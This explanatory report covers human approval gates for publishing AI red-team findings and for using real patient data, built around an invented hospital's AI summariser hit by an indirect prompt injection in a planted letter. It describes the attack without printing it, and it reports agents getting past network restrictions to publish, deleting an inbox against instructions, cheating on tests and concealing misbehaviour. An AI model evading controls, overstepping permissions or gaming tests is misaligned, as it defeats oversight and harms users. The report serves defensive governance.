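# Human approval for publishing serious AI security findings and for using real patient data in red-team work

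## The two approvals and the terms needed to understand them

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A red team can repeat or reverse most of what it does, but it cannot undo telling outsiders how an attack works or reading a real patient's record. Before either step, the team should stop at an approval gate, a point it may not pass until a named person with authority gives recorded permission for one specific action.

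Release approval allows a team to share a finding outside the team. It covers one finding, a list of recipients and the material they will get, so approval to write to one company does not cover a conference talk. Patient-data approval allows a team to run tests that involve real patients' records, whether the testers copy those records into a test system, view them on a screen or attack the live system that stores them. Neither approval includes the other. A team approved to test on real records may still lack approval to tell anyone what it found. High-impact findings, whose early release could seriously harm people who cannot yet protect themselves, may also come from teams that have never used patient data.

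### An invented hospital

This example uses an invented hospital that holds the records of 12,000 patients. Its doctors use an AI assistant that summarises these records. An application vendor built the assistant on another company's language model. A red team sets up a test copy and loads it with 500 synthetic patients, meaning invented records that describe no real person.

The testers put a referral letter in one synthetic patient's file. The letter contains a few planted lines addressed to the assistant. A tester then plays the doctor and asks for a summary of that patient. The assistant reads the letter with the rest of the file, treats the planted lines as an instruction, fetches a different patient's record and shows it in the answer.

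The record on the screen is fictional, so no one's privacy has been violated. The testers do not know whether the same letter would work on the live system, which holds 12,000 real records. They are tempted to try it there, which would need patient-data approval, and to tell somebody about it, which would need release approval.

### Words for the attack and the weakness

AI researchers borrowed the term "red team" from security and broadened it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) explains that it originally meant a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. In AI, it came to cover tests for a much broader set of flaws, including tests by outsiders who may not have the company's consent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often adversarial,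 to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, without mentioning authorisation. An approval gate makes most sense with the older meaning, because a person can grant or refuse permission only to a team that answers to somebody.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by independence into in-house staff, contractors and third parties with no contract. A third-party researcher has no manager at the company to ask for approval, but can hope for a safe harbour, which is the company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its published rules.

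The attack on the hospital is a prompt injection, in which untrusted text is joined to the application designer's instructions and the model treats that text as an instruction too. NIST calls this kind indirect because the attacker controls something the system reads (here a letter) and never types into the chat. In a jailbreak, the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on what the model will produce. People often confuse the two. The developer and blogger Simon Willison criticised NIST for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the 2025 glossary gives them separate entries. The difference matters to a hospital because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, while a doctor who asks for a summary of a poisoned file has done nothing wrong.

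A flaw is any condition that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shared reporting form for AI problems, treats flaws as the broadest category, which requires neither a malicious person nor any harm so far. If the assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, that is a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a security property, such as the confidentiality of a record. The planted letter shows a vulnerability, provided the result holds up.

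The literature uses these terms more loosely. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that helps finders and companies deal with each other, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words, but their definition also covers safety. A reader who moves between security and AI papers should check which sense the writer means.

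A finding is a weakness that a red team believes it has found, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The term includes unconfirmed weaknesses because people often have to decide who may know about a problem before they are sure it is real. A proof of concept is the input or code that demonstrates a vulnerability. In ordinary software it may be a program that takes skill to write and run. In the hospital it is a few lines of English that anybody who sees them can paste into another letter. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, lists a "minimized proof of concept" among the parts of an ideal report. For the hospital, that would mean the shortest text that still makes the assistant fetch the wrong record.

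### What counts as patient data

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects the privacy of protected health information (PHI). *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes PHI as medical records and other individually identifiable health information. It also lists who must follow the rule: health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and providers that carry out certain transactions electronically.

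According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, information is probably PHI if it identifies a person and reveals something about that person's health, treatment or payment for treatment. The regulation, as Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces it, covers past, present and future payment for care, so a named patient's bill for a scan qualifies even if it contains no diagnosis. The definition excludes certain education records, employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, and information about people who died more than 50 years ago, according to NIST's online glossary.

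Nearly everything in the live store is PHI, but the 500 synthetic records are not, because they don't describe real people. De-identified data consists of real records that someone has altered, using one of two methods that HIPAA defines, so that the people in them are not reasonably identifiable.

Testers can also misunderstand what it means to "touch" patient data. Morgan Lewis points out that processing health data inside an AI system may be a "use" that HIPAA regulates. On that reading, a red team that runs an automated attack over real records has used patient data, even if it looks only at a pass or fail count. The test still needs approval, even if the team promises that no human will read the output.

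### Three acts that people call disclosure

Suppose one of the hospital's testers says that the team ought to disclose the problem. The tester could mean any of three acts.

A private report goes to whoever can fix the flaw. For the hospital, that is first the application vendor and perhaps also the model's developer. The report includes the full proof of concept because the people fixing the flaw have to reproduce the failure.

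A limited warning goes to defenders, such as other hospitals that run the same assistant. It gives them enough information to protect themselves, such as advice to stop the assistant from reading letters from outside, but leaves out the lines that make the attack work.

Full publication puts everything, proof of concept included, in front of anyone who cares to read it.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* divides the options differently, into no disclosure, private disclosure, limited disclosure and full disclosure. "Private disclosure" there means that a vendor quietly tells its own customers about a problem it already knows of, not that a finder writes to the vendor. Limited disclosure matches the warning to defenders, and its purpose is to slow attackers down while somebody builds and installs a fix.

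There are also arguments for both extremes. People who favour full disclosure hold that customers should know how bad a problem is so that they can press the vendor to fix it, and that other researchers need the details to confirm the problem. People who favour silence hope that attackers will never find the flaw on their own. CERT/CC note that data on whether attackers do are hard to come by, since these vulnerabilities are by definition hidden.

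AI developer Anthropic separates the three acts in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a policy for reports from 1 January 2027 onwards. The company first reports privately to the vendor or maintainer (the person or group that looks after a piece of software, often unpaid), later shares details with defenders, and generally publishes full technical details only after users have had some weeks to install a patch. Anthropic describes the second step as sharing details "publicly with defenders", which means attackers can read them too. A public warning of this kind is limited only by what it leaves out. A warning sent to a closed list of hospitals also has a limited readership, as long as nobody on the list passes it on.

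In coordinated disclosure, the finder first privately tells those who can fix the vulnerability, then tells the public later on an announced timetable. CERT/CC describes it as "a process, not an event", in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with the information they have, who else needs to know what, and when.

The quiet period in the middle is the embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* describes it as an informal agreement among the participants not to publish information about a vulnerability until some future time. That information includes exploits, so an embargo covers the hospital's letter as well as the write-up that explains it. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US federal agencies, tells them to recognise that anyone who has vulnerability information can publish it at any time, without notice. An embargo therefore depends mostly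 on the good faith of the people inside it, and each release approval brings in more people.

Under HIPAA, "disclosure" has a different meaning. It is the release of information, or the giving of access to it, outside the entity that holds it, according to the old copy of the regulation in Interhack's *Part 160*. If the hospital hires an outside firm and one of the firm's testers sees a real record, that is a disclosure under HIPAA, even if the finding has not left the team. Lawyers and security staff can therefore mean different things when they say that no disclosure has occurred.

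### AI as the flawed system and AI as the finder

Flaws like the one in the hospital's AI assistant are awkward to report because several parties can each fix part of the problem. The vendor can change how the assistant handles letters, the model's developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, and the hospital can restrict which records the assistant can fetch. Other companies may also be affected, since Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar systems. If a report of such a transferable flaw gets out early, it can help attackers target products whose makers haven't heard about the flaw. The evidence is also less consistent than in ordinary software, since a model may obey the planted instructions on one attempt and ignore them on the next. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports of flaws in a system's outputs to state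 how often the bad result appears.

AI can also find flaws in ordinary software, where the difficulty is the number of findings. Anthropic says its tools find vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply, and much of its policy aims to keep the reports from overwhelming the people who receive them. A human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before it is sent, which is the stage where release approval belongs. Each report is labeled as an AI discovery, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. This is the developer's own account of how it intends to act, and the new timetable has not yet taken effect.

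The two situations can coincide. The hospital's red team might use one model to write thousands of variant letters and try them on the assistant. If that model can also send email or open a public bug report, it can release a finding before anyone has approved the release. The team therefore has to require approval through the model's permissions as well as its own habits.

### The order of the work

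Published accounts of disclosure tend to start once somebody has found a weakness. CERT/CC list discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* opens with the collection of reports, followed by their analysis. Neither sequence has a separate step for what a red team decides before it tests, or between finding something and reporting it, and those are the places where the two approvals first fall:

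1. The team plans the test, chooses its data and writes the rules of engagement, the signed document that sets out what the test may touch, how, when, and when it must stop.
2. **Patient-data approval.** If the plan calls for real records, work stops here until the named person has decided. A test on synthetic records alone passes straight through.
3. The team runs the test within those rules.
4. The team checks the finding and restricts knowledge of it under a containment plan, the written rules on who may know, where the material is kept and what happens if it leaks.
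5. **Release approval.** The named person decides whether the finding may leave the team, to whom, and with how much detail.
6. The team sends the private report, and the parties agree on an embargo.
7. The parties work on a fix, and defenders receive a limited warning if they need one.
8. The team publishes in full, in part or not at all.

Release approval is needed again before the warning in step 7 and before any publication in step 8, because each permission covers one action. Patient-data approval may also be needed again. For example, the hospital's testers passed straight through step 2, but at step 4 they want to know whether their letter works outside the test copy. If they propose to test it on the live system, they return to step 2.

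## Why a named person must approve release and patient-data access

The hospital's testers know more about the planted letter than anyone else, but there are four arguments for having someone else decide whether to try it on the live system or send it to the vendor. Nobody can undo either step, the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the test, somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards, and the testers have an interest in going ahead and may be wrong. Some of these arguments apply much more strongly to one approval than to the other.

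### Nobody can undo either step

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had published work without approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network, and posted its work publicly.

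OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already read it and used the technique. Six record-setting entries in a row cite it, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. Nobody was hurt, because the post revealed only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained the hospital's letter, everyone who read it before it was closed would still have a working attack.

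Seeing a patient's record is irreversible in a different way, because the hospital can delete a tester's copy but can't make the tester forget a neighbour's diagnosis. The problem also lasts longer. Publishing the letter does little damage once every hospital has installed a fix, but HIPAA protects a record long after the patient has died.

Withholding a finding can also cause irreversible harm, for example if an attacker uses the letter on a hospital that nobody warned. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to stop and decide, but not to refuse by default.

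### The people at risk did not agree to the test

The hospital agreed to the test when it signed the rules of engagement, but its 12,000 patients did not. Neither did the patients of other hospitals that use the same assistant, whose records would be at risk if the letter got out. Testers have no right to risk the privacy of people who haven't agreed to it.

This argument is strongest for patient-data access, because the test itself exposes a particular person's record, whereas the harm from releasing a finding depends on someone choosing to use the attack.

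The approver isn't a patient either, and usually won't have asked any. Giving the approver the decision protects patients only if that person has a duty to them and little to gain from the test, so the head of the red team is a poor choice. The US Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, an undated guide for the department's research teams, tells them to keep privacy-sensitive data out of an AI service until the data owner and the responsible institution have approved the exact service and workflow. It recommends synthetic, public or minimised data for early tests.

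An approver who considers only the privacy of the records used in a test will refuse too often. Patients never agreed to an insecure assistant either, and such a test may be the only way to learn that the assistant is insecure.

### Somebody has to answer for the decision

If a test exposes real records, patients and regulators will want to know who allowed it. The hospital can't give a useful answer if each tester assumed another had permission.

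The Department of Energy guide tells teams to record the scientific owner, the technical owner, the data owner and the person responsible for approving consequential actions. It adds that an AI system "cannot own a decision or accept risk." The guide is one department's advice to its own researchers and would not settle a legal dispute about a hospital. It does explain why the approver should be a named person, since a shared mailbox or a model can record an approval but can't be held accountable for it.

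The legal argument for a named approver is stronger for patient data, because a privacy law already governs the use of the records. For release, the approver may instead have to check a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement with the vendor. In both cases, naming an approver does little unless that person has the authority to refuse, because otherwise the hospital has only chosen someone to blame.

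### The finder may be biased or wrong

Even a tester acting in good faith can have a personal stake in these decisions. Someone who has spent three months on an attack wants it to matter, and there may be a conference deadline or credit for whoever reports first. Real patient records also make the work easier for the tester who says that nothing else will do.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers vulnerabilities the company finds in other people's software, requires a security engineer to review findings from automated systems before a report goes out. If a security engineer found the vulnerability, a second one must review the report. The reviewers check accuracy, reproducibility and quality, which would catch a false alarm. But a correct and reproducible report can still go to the wrong people, so release approval has to cover the recipients as well.

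AI finders pose their own risks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would allow, or it may misjudge how much an action affects. Planted instructions may hijack it. It may also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. Hijacking is a particular concern in red-team work because the agent may spend all day reading letters written to hijack a model.

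Anthropic uses a second model to review its coding agent's actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A human approver can take a similar precaution by reading the test log and the exact material for release before reading the finder's case for going ahead.

### An instruction to an AI agent is not an approval

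Suppose the hospital's team gives an AI agent access to the test copy and tells it, "Report anything serious, but check with us first." This instruction only adds a sentence to the text that the model reads. It does not create an approval gate, though the team may feel that it does.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. In the GitHub case, the model had two conflicting sets of instructions and acted on the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

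The Department of Energy guide therefore says authorisation should be kept outside the model, because a prompt such as "never delete files" is not an access control. The operating system, database or other software has to deny actions the team has not allowed. The guide requires human approval before a system sends email, posts, publishes or contacts an external service, which covers every way the hospital's agent could release a finding. It also warns against any workflow that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A red-team agent with real records, planted letters and an email account has all three. The team should remove one of them or put an enforced control or a person between them.

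The guide says, "Do not approve a vague future action." Permission to report anything serious is vague in this way because, when the team gives it, nobody has seen the finding, chosen the recipients or read the message. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent moved to delete the shared copies on the server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

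Anthropic built software to catch this kind of overreach, but in a test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. The sample is small, but people also make the mistake of applying an earlier approval to a new request.

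Outside controls can fail as well. OpenAI's model got past both an instruction and a technical restriction. The company paused access, then added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can halt a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the control worked. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The hospital's team could go further and give its agent no outside account, so that a person has to send each report.

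### Approval can delay a warning

Requiring approval can delay an urgent warning to defenders, for example when the approver is on holiday. During the delay, attackers may already be using the flaw, or somebody else may find it. A team that ignores this problem will end up with testers who release findings without approval.

The team can reduce the delay by agreeing on the exceptions in advance. OpenAI normally makes a vulnerability public only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer, but under its policy it may publish without consent in several circumstances, including when there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw, when the vendor cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, and when users or the public need protection. The company's own review is still required in these cases. A red team can write similar rules for its approval process, with a deputy for the approver,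 a deadline for an answer, and permission to send a limited warning immediately if an attack is under way.

These exceptions leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company leaves its timelines open-ended because it expects AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to resolve. This helps developers, but it gives defenders no date to plan around. Neither document states how long the internal review takes, so outsiders can't tell how much delay it adds.

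The objection has less force against patient-data approval. The hospital's testers can carry on with their 500 synthetic patients while they wait.

### An employer can bury a result

A person with the power to block a release that would help attackers could also use it to block one that would embarrass the company. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

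OpenAI let METR report that it had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had run on the same setup, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. The same condition applied to METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR said the cuts to the GPT-5 report were details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them affected the conclusions or tone.

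That evidence is somewhat reassuring, but it all comes from an evaluator that relied on the developer for access. If a company blocked a report completely, the public might never learn of it, so the published cases can't show how often suppression happens.

The better reply is to limit the grounds for refusal. An approver should be allowed to hold back a finding only if it would help attackers or expose confidential data, and should have to give the reason in writing. The testers should be able to appeal to someone outside the communications department, whose job is to protect the company's reputation. Outsiders can help with the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against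 users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The release of an ordinary in-house finding would still depend on the employer's good faith.

Requiring approval to use patient data can also hide bad news, though less directly. A hospital can avoid learning that the letter works on its live system by never letting anyone test it there.

### Busy approvers may say yes to everything

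There is far more data on this objection than on the others, although it comes from people supervising AI agents rather than from red teams. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

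Three experiments come closer, because the researchers planted requests that people ought to have refused:

- Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.
- Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some approved every action one by one, some had a model screen the actions first, and some wrote their own rules in advance.
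- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions, and four groups saw different amounts of information.

| Experiment | What people saw | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ordinary permission prompt | 910 of 1,053 (86.4%) |
| Yan | A prompt for every action | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
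| Yan | A prompt where their own rule was "ask" | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |

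People approved many bad requests in every experiment, although the tasks differ too much to rank the experiments. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers had no systems of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

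Two of the unrequested actions in Yan's study resemble those that need approval in this report. Among people who saw a prompt for every action, 35% let the assistant read private messages and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), then approved a larger share of the actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because the people who wrote rules saw prompts only for actions they had not already allowed or banned.

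Hossain and colleagues studied a mistake that a release approver could easily make. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, and an agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The hospital's equivalent would be a request to send the vendor a screenshot that came from the live system several steps earlier. Most of the improvement in the table came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further. The estimated gain over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. People also took about twice as long with the clearest screen as with the short prompt (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

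*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files in real use. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Earlier approvals are therefore a bad reason to stop asking for new ones.

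An approver may also rely too much on an AI system's opinion, such as a severity rating from the model that found the flaw. Researchers call this automation bias and have studied it mostly in medicine. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

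Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

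*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a much smaller effect. Experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors worse but not more common. The experts had made their own estimates before getting the AI's advice, which may partly explain the lower figure. An approver could likewise write down their own view of the risk before looking at the model's rating, though none of these studies tested this on approvals.

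None of them measured whether approval prevents harm to patients or to users of a flawed system. Anthropic came closest by comparing real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. A model graded the harm, and the comparison included no sessions without approval. A proper test would compare the number of leaked findings and exposed records between red teams with and without an approval requirement.

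The best clue so far is that people seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they want a different design, but a plan gives them something to judge. The Department of Energy guide tells teams to keep approval requests rare enough that reviewers read them, and not to rely on an approval button that hides the exact action. The hospital's approver might see five requests in a month-long test, which leaves time to open the attachment and ask where the screenshot came from.

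## Deciding whether a test needs real patient data, and who may approve it

The hospital's testers have a letter that works in the test copy, and they want to try it on the live system. Before they ask for approval, they should write down what they could learn from real records that they couldn't learn from invented ones. Sometimes there is nothing, but when there is a good answer, it often concerns only a few records or one setting, so they can ask for much less than access to all 12,000 patients' records.

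The team can choose between four kinds of data. In order of increasing risk to patients, these are synthetic records, de-identified records, a limited data set (real records without names but with dates and postcodes), and live PHI.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic patients are enough to show that the assistant follows planted instructions, because the result depends on the letter and the assistant, not on whether the patient is real. The team can repeat the attack a thousand times and, once it has release approval, give the vendor the complete log without exposing any patient.

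A project can do much of its work with invented data. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024), Google's AI company DeepMind used invented data to design and build Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. DeepMind used real records only when it reached safety testing, and the way it got them led to a long dispute, described below.

Synthetic records are usually tidier than real ones. A real file may contain 15 years of notes, a badly scanned letter and a warning about another patient with the same name. If the assistant makes mistakes only with files like that, a test using 500 neat synthetic records may miss them. Testers can make the records messier on purpose, but only in ways they have thought of. They should also find out how the synthetic records were made, since a model trained on real records can reproduce parts of them.

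Tests for leaked training data are harder with invented records. In a common version, the tester gives the model the opening of a record from its training data and checks whether the model supplies the rest. The tester needs the real record to recognise a match. A developer can instead plant invented records and try to extract them later, which measures how readily the model memorises. The records must be planted before training, and this method can't show whether a particular patient's record has leaked.

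### De-identified records

Under the current HIPAA rule (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*), health information is not protected health information (PHI) if it does not identify anyone and there is no reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify a person. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two methods that meet this standard.

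The Safe Harbor method is a checklist, unrelated to the safe harbour that protects researchers from legal action. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every date more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient.

In the Expert Determination method, someone with suitable statistical knowledge finds that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. According to Mondaq, the expert needs no particular degree or certificate, so the hospital has to judge whether the expert is competent.

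Safe Harbor is easier to check, but it removes information that some tests need. If a record gives only the year, a test can't show whether the assistant confuses the order of two medication changes. An expert may be able to leave more detail in. Letters are difficult under either method because people put identifying facts in ordinary sentences. For example, a letter that describes the patient as the town's mayor identifies her even without her name. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) covers free-text fields in a separate question.

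Testers can use de-identified files to check how the assistant handles real medical language and long histories. These files don't show the permissions on the live system, and they are a poor test of whether a model leaks names, because the names have been removed.

### Australia's published billing records

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health put billing records, some going back to 1984, for a random tenth of the population on a public website. It believed it had de-identified them. The records covered about 2.5 million people according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018), the national privacy regulator, and about 2.9 million according to *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017).

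The department had encrypted the identification numbers of patients and doctors, merged the states and territories into four regions, removed rare items and shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks. It also published an outline of how the encryption worked. Culnane and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, guessed the algorithm from that outline and recovered the doctors' numbers. The department took the data down on 8 September, the day it heard about this, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times.

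The researchers then looked for patients, which required no decryption. They took facts from Wikipedia and news stories, such as a mother's year of birth and her children's birthdays, and searched for billing records that fitted. Of 43 searches, seven matched exactly one person. More than 55,000 mothers in the data had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them unique, and would have made the data much less useful for pregnancy research.

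A unique match can still be the wrong person, because someone among the 90% of Australians outside the sample might share the same facts. OAIC gave this as one reason for finding that patients were not "reasonably identifiable" in law, although doctors were. It accepts in a footnote that the researchers probably did re-identify a few patients. Culnane and colleagues could sometimes rule out a coincidence using billing figures for the whole population. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), they object to OAIC's conclusion. An approver should take the disagreement seriously, because a dataset can pass the legal test even when a determined person can identify some of the people in it.

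The approval process failed too. An internal council had agreed to the release on the understanding that executives would give final approval. Officials later briefed a deputy secretary and ministers, but the department could not produce any formal, documented decision to publish. It had also relied on a 2013 review of an older prescription dataset. A separate department, Human Services, gave that dataset only to approved researchers, under conditions on storage and destruction, and fewer than 20 clients used it in 2016. Letting anyone download the data changed the risk, but nobody repeated the assessment. Afterwards, the publishing department required the Deputy Secretary of its Health Benefits Group to approve every release of the two kinds of billing data.

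Red teams that want to test re-identification should get written permission for that specific activity. The Australian government responded to the case by proposing to make re-identifying published government data a crime, effective from the day of the announcement. Parliament had not passed the bill by December 2017. Culnane and colleagues warned that researchers who reported their results could be confessing to a crime.

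### Limited data sets

A limited data set leaves out the direct identifiers of patients and their relatives, employers and household members, but it is still PHI and can include exact dates, towns and postcodes. HIPAA allows a hospital to share one for research, public health or health care operations only if the recipient signs a data use agreement (Bricker, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*).

The dates in a limited data set make it useful for tests that de-identified data can't support. For example, the hospital's team could check whether the assistant reports last month's potassium result as today's. The team could not use the same data to test whether patients can be identified, because the data use agreement must forbid recipients from identifying or contacting anyone, according to the University of Texas System's privacy manual. A tester who identified a patient by matching an admission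 date to a local news story would break the agreement, even if the purpose was to warn the hospital.

Someone has to see the full records to remove identifiers from them. If an outside firm does this for the hospital, it also needs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires for companies that handle PHI on a hospital's behalf. HHS's *Limited Data Set Usage* confirms that one document can serve as both agreements.

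### Live records

Using real patient records in the live system is worth the risk only when the test is about that system or those particular records. For example, the team may need to know whether the live permissions stop a ward doctor's AI assistant from fetching psychiatric notes, or whether old letters already contain text that the assistant mistakes for instructions.

Even then, the testers may not have to read any patient records. An administrator can look up the permission settings. Before a leak test, the team should ask the vendor whether anyone trained the model on the hospital's records. For the test itself, the hospital can compare the model's answers with the real records on its own machines and give the testers only the number of matches. This still uses patient data and needs approval, but far fewer people see the data.

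The hospital can also add synthetic patients to the live system and aim the attack at them. This is the best option for the planted letter, but it still requires patient-data approval because the assistant can reach all 12,000 real records and may fetch one of them by mistake.

### Health care operations or research

HIPAA lets a hospital use PHI without asking each patient when the purpose is treatment, payment or "health care operations." Operations include the management work of complying with HIPAA, so a hospital that attacks its own assistant to check whether records are safe has a good case that the test qualifies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), creating de-identified data or a limited data set is also an operation, so hospital staff can prepare a safer version of the records without patients' authorisation.

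Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. If the red team ran the same attack at six hospitals to measure how often such assistants fail, it would probably be doing research. Publishing a result doesn't by itself make the work research, because a hospital can test its assistant for its own purposes and later describe the flaw. The work is harder to classify if the team plans from the beginning both to test for the hospital and to publish. Before testing, that team should ask the hospital's ethics board whether the work is research, because the team has an obvious interest in calling it operations.

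Research on protected health information (PHI) normally needs either each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board (the American term for a research ethics board) or a privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the PHI. The risk finding depends partly on a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as possible. Researchers who use a limited data set under a data use agreement do not need a waiver. NIH's *Limited Data Set and Data Use Agreement* (2019) also lists two narrow activities that do not need one, preparing a research project and studying people who have died.

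The hospital must also follow the minimum necessary rule, which requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires, whether the test counts as operations or as research under a waiver. For example, a test of whether the assistant mixes up two patients needs only two records. The hospital should also limit the data fields, the number of testers and the days of access to what the test needs.

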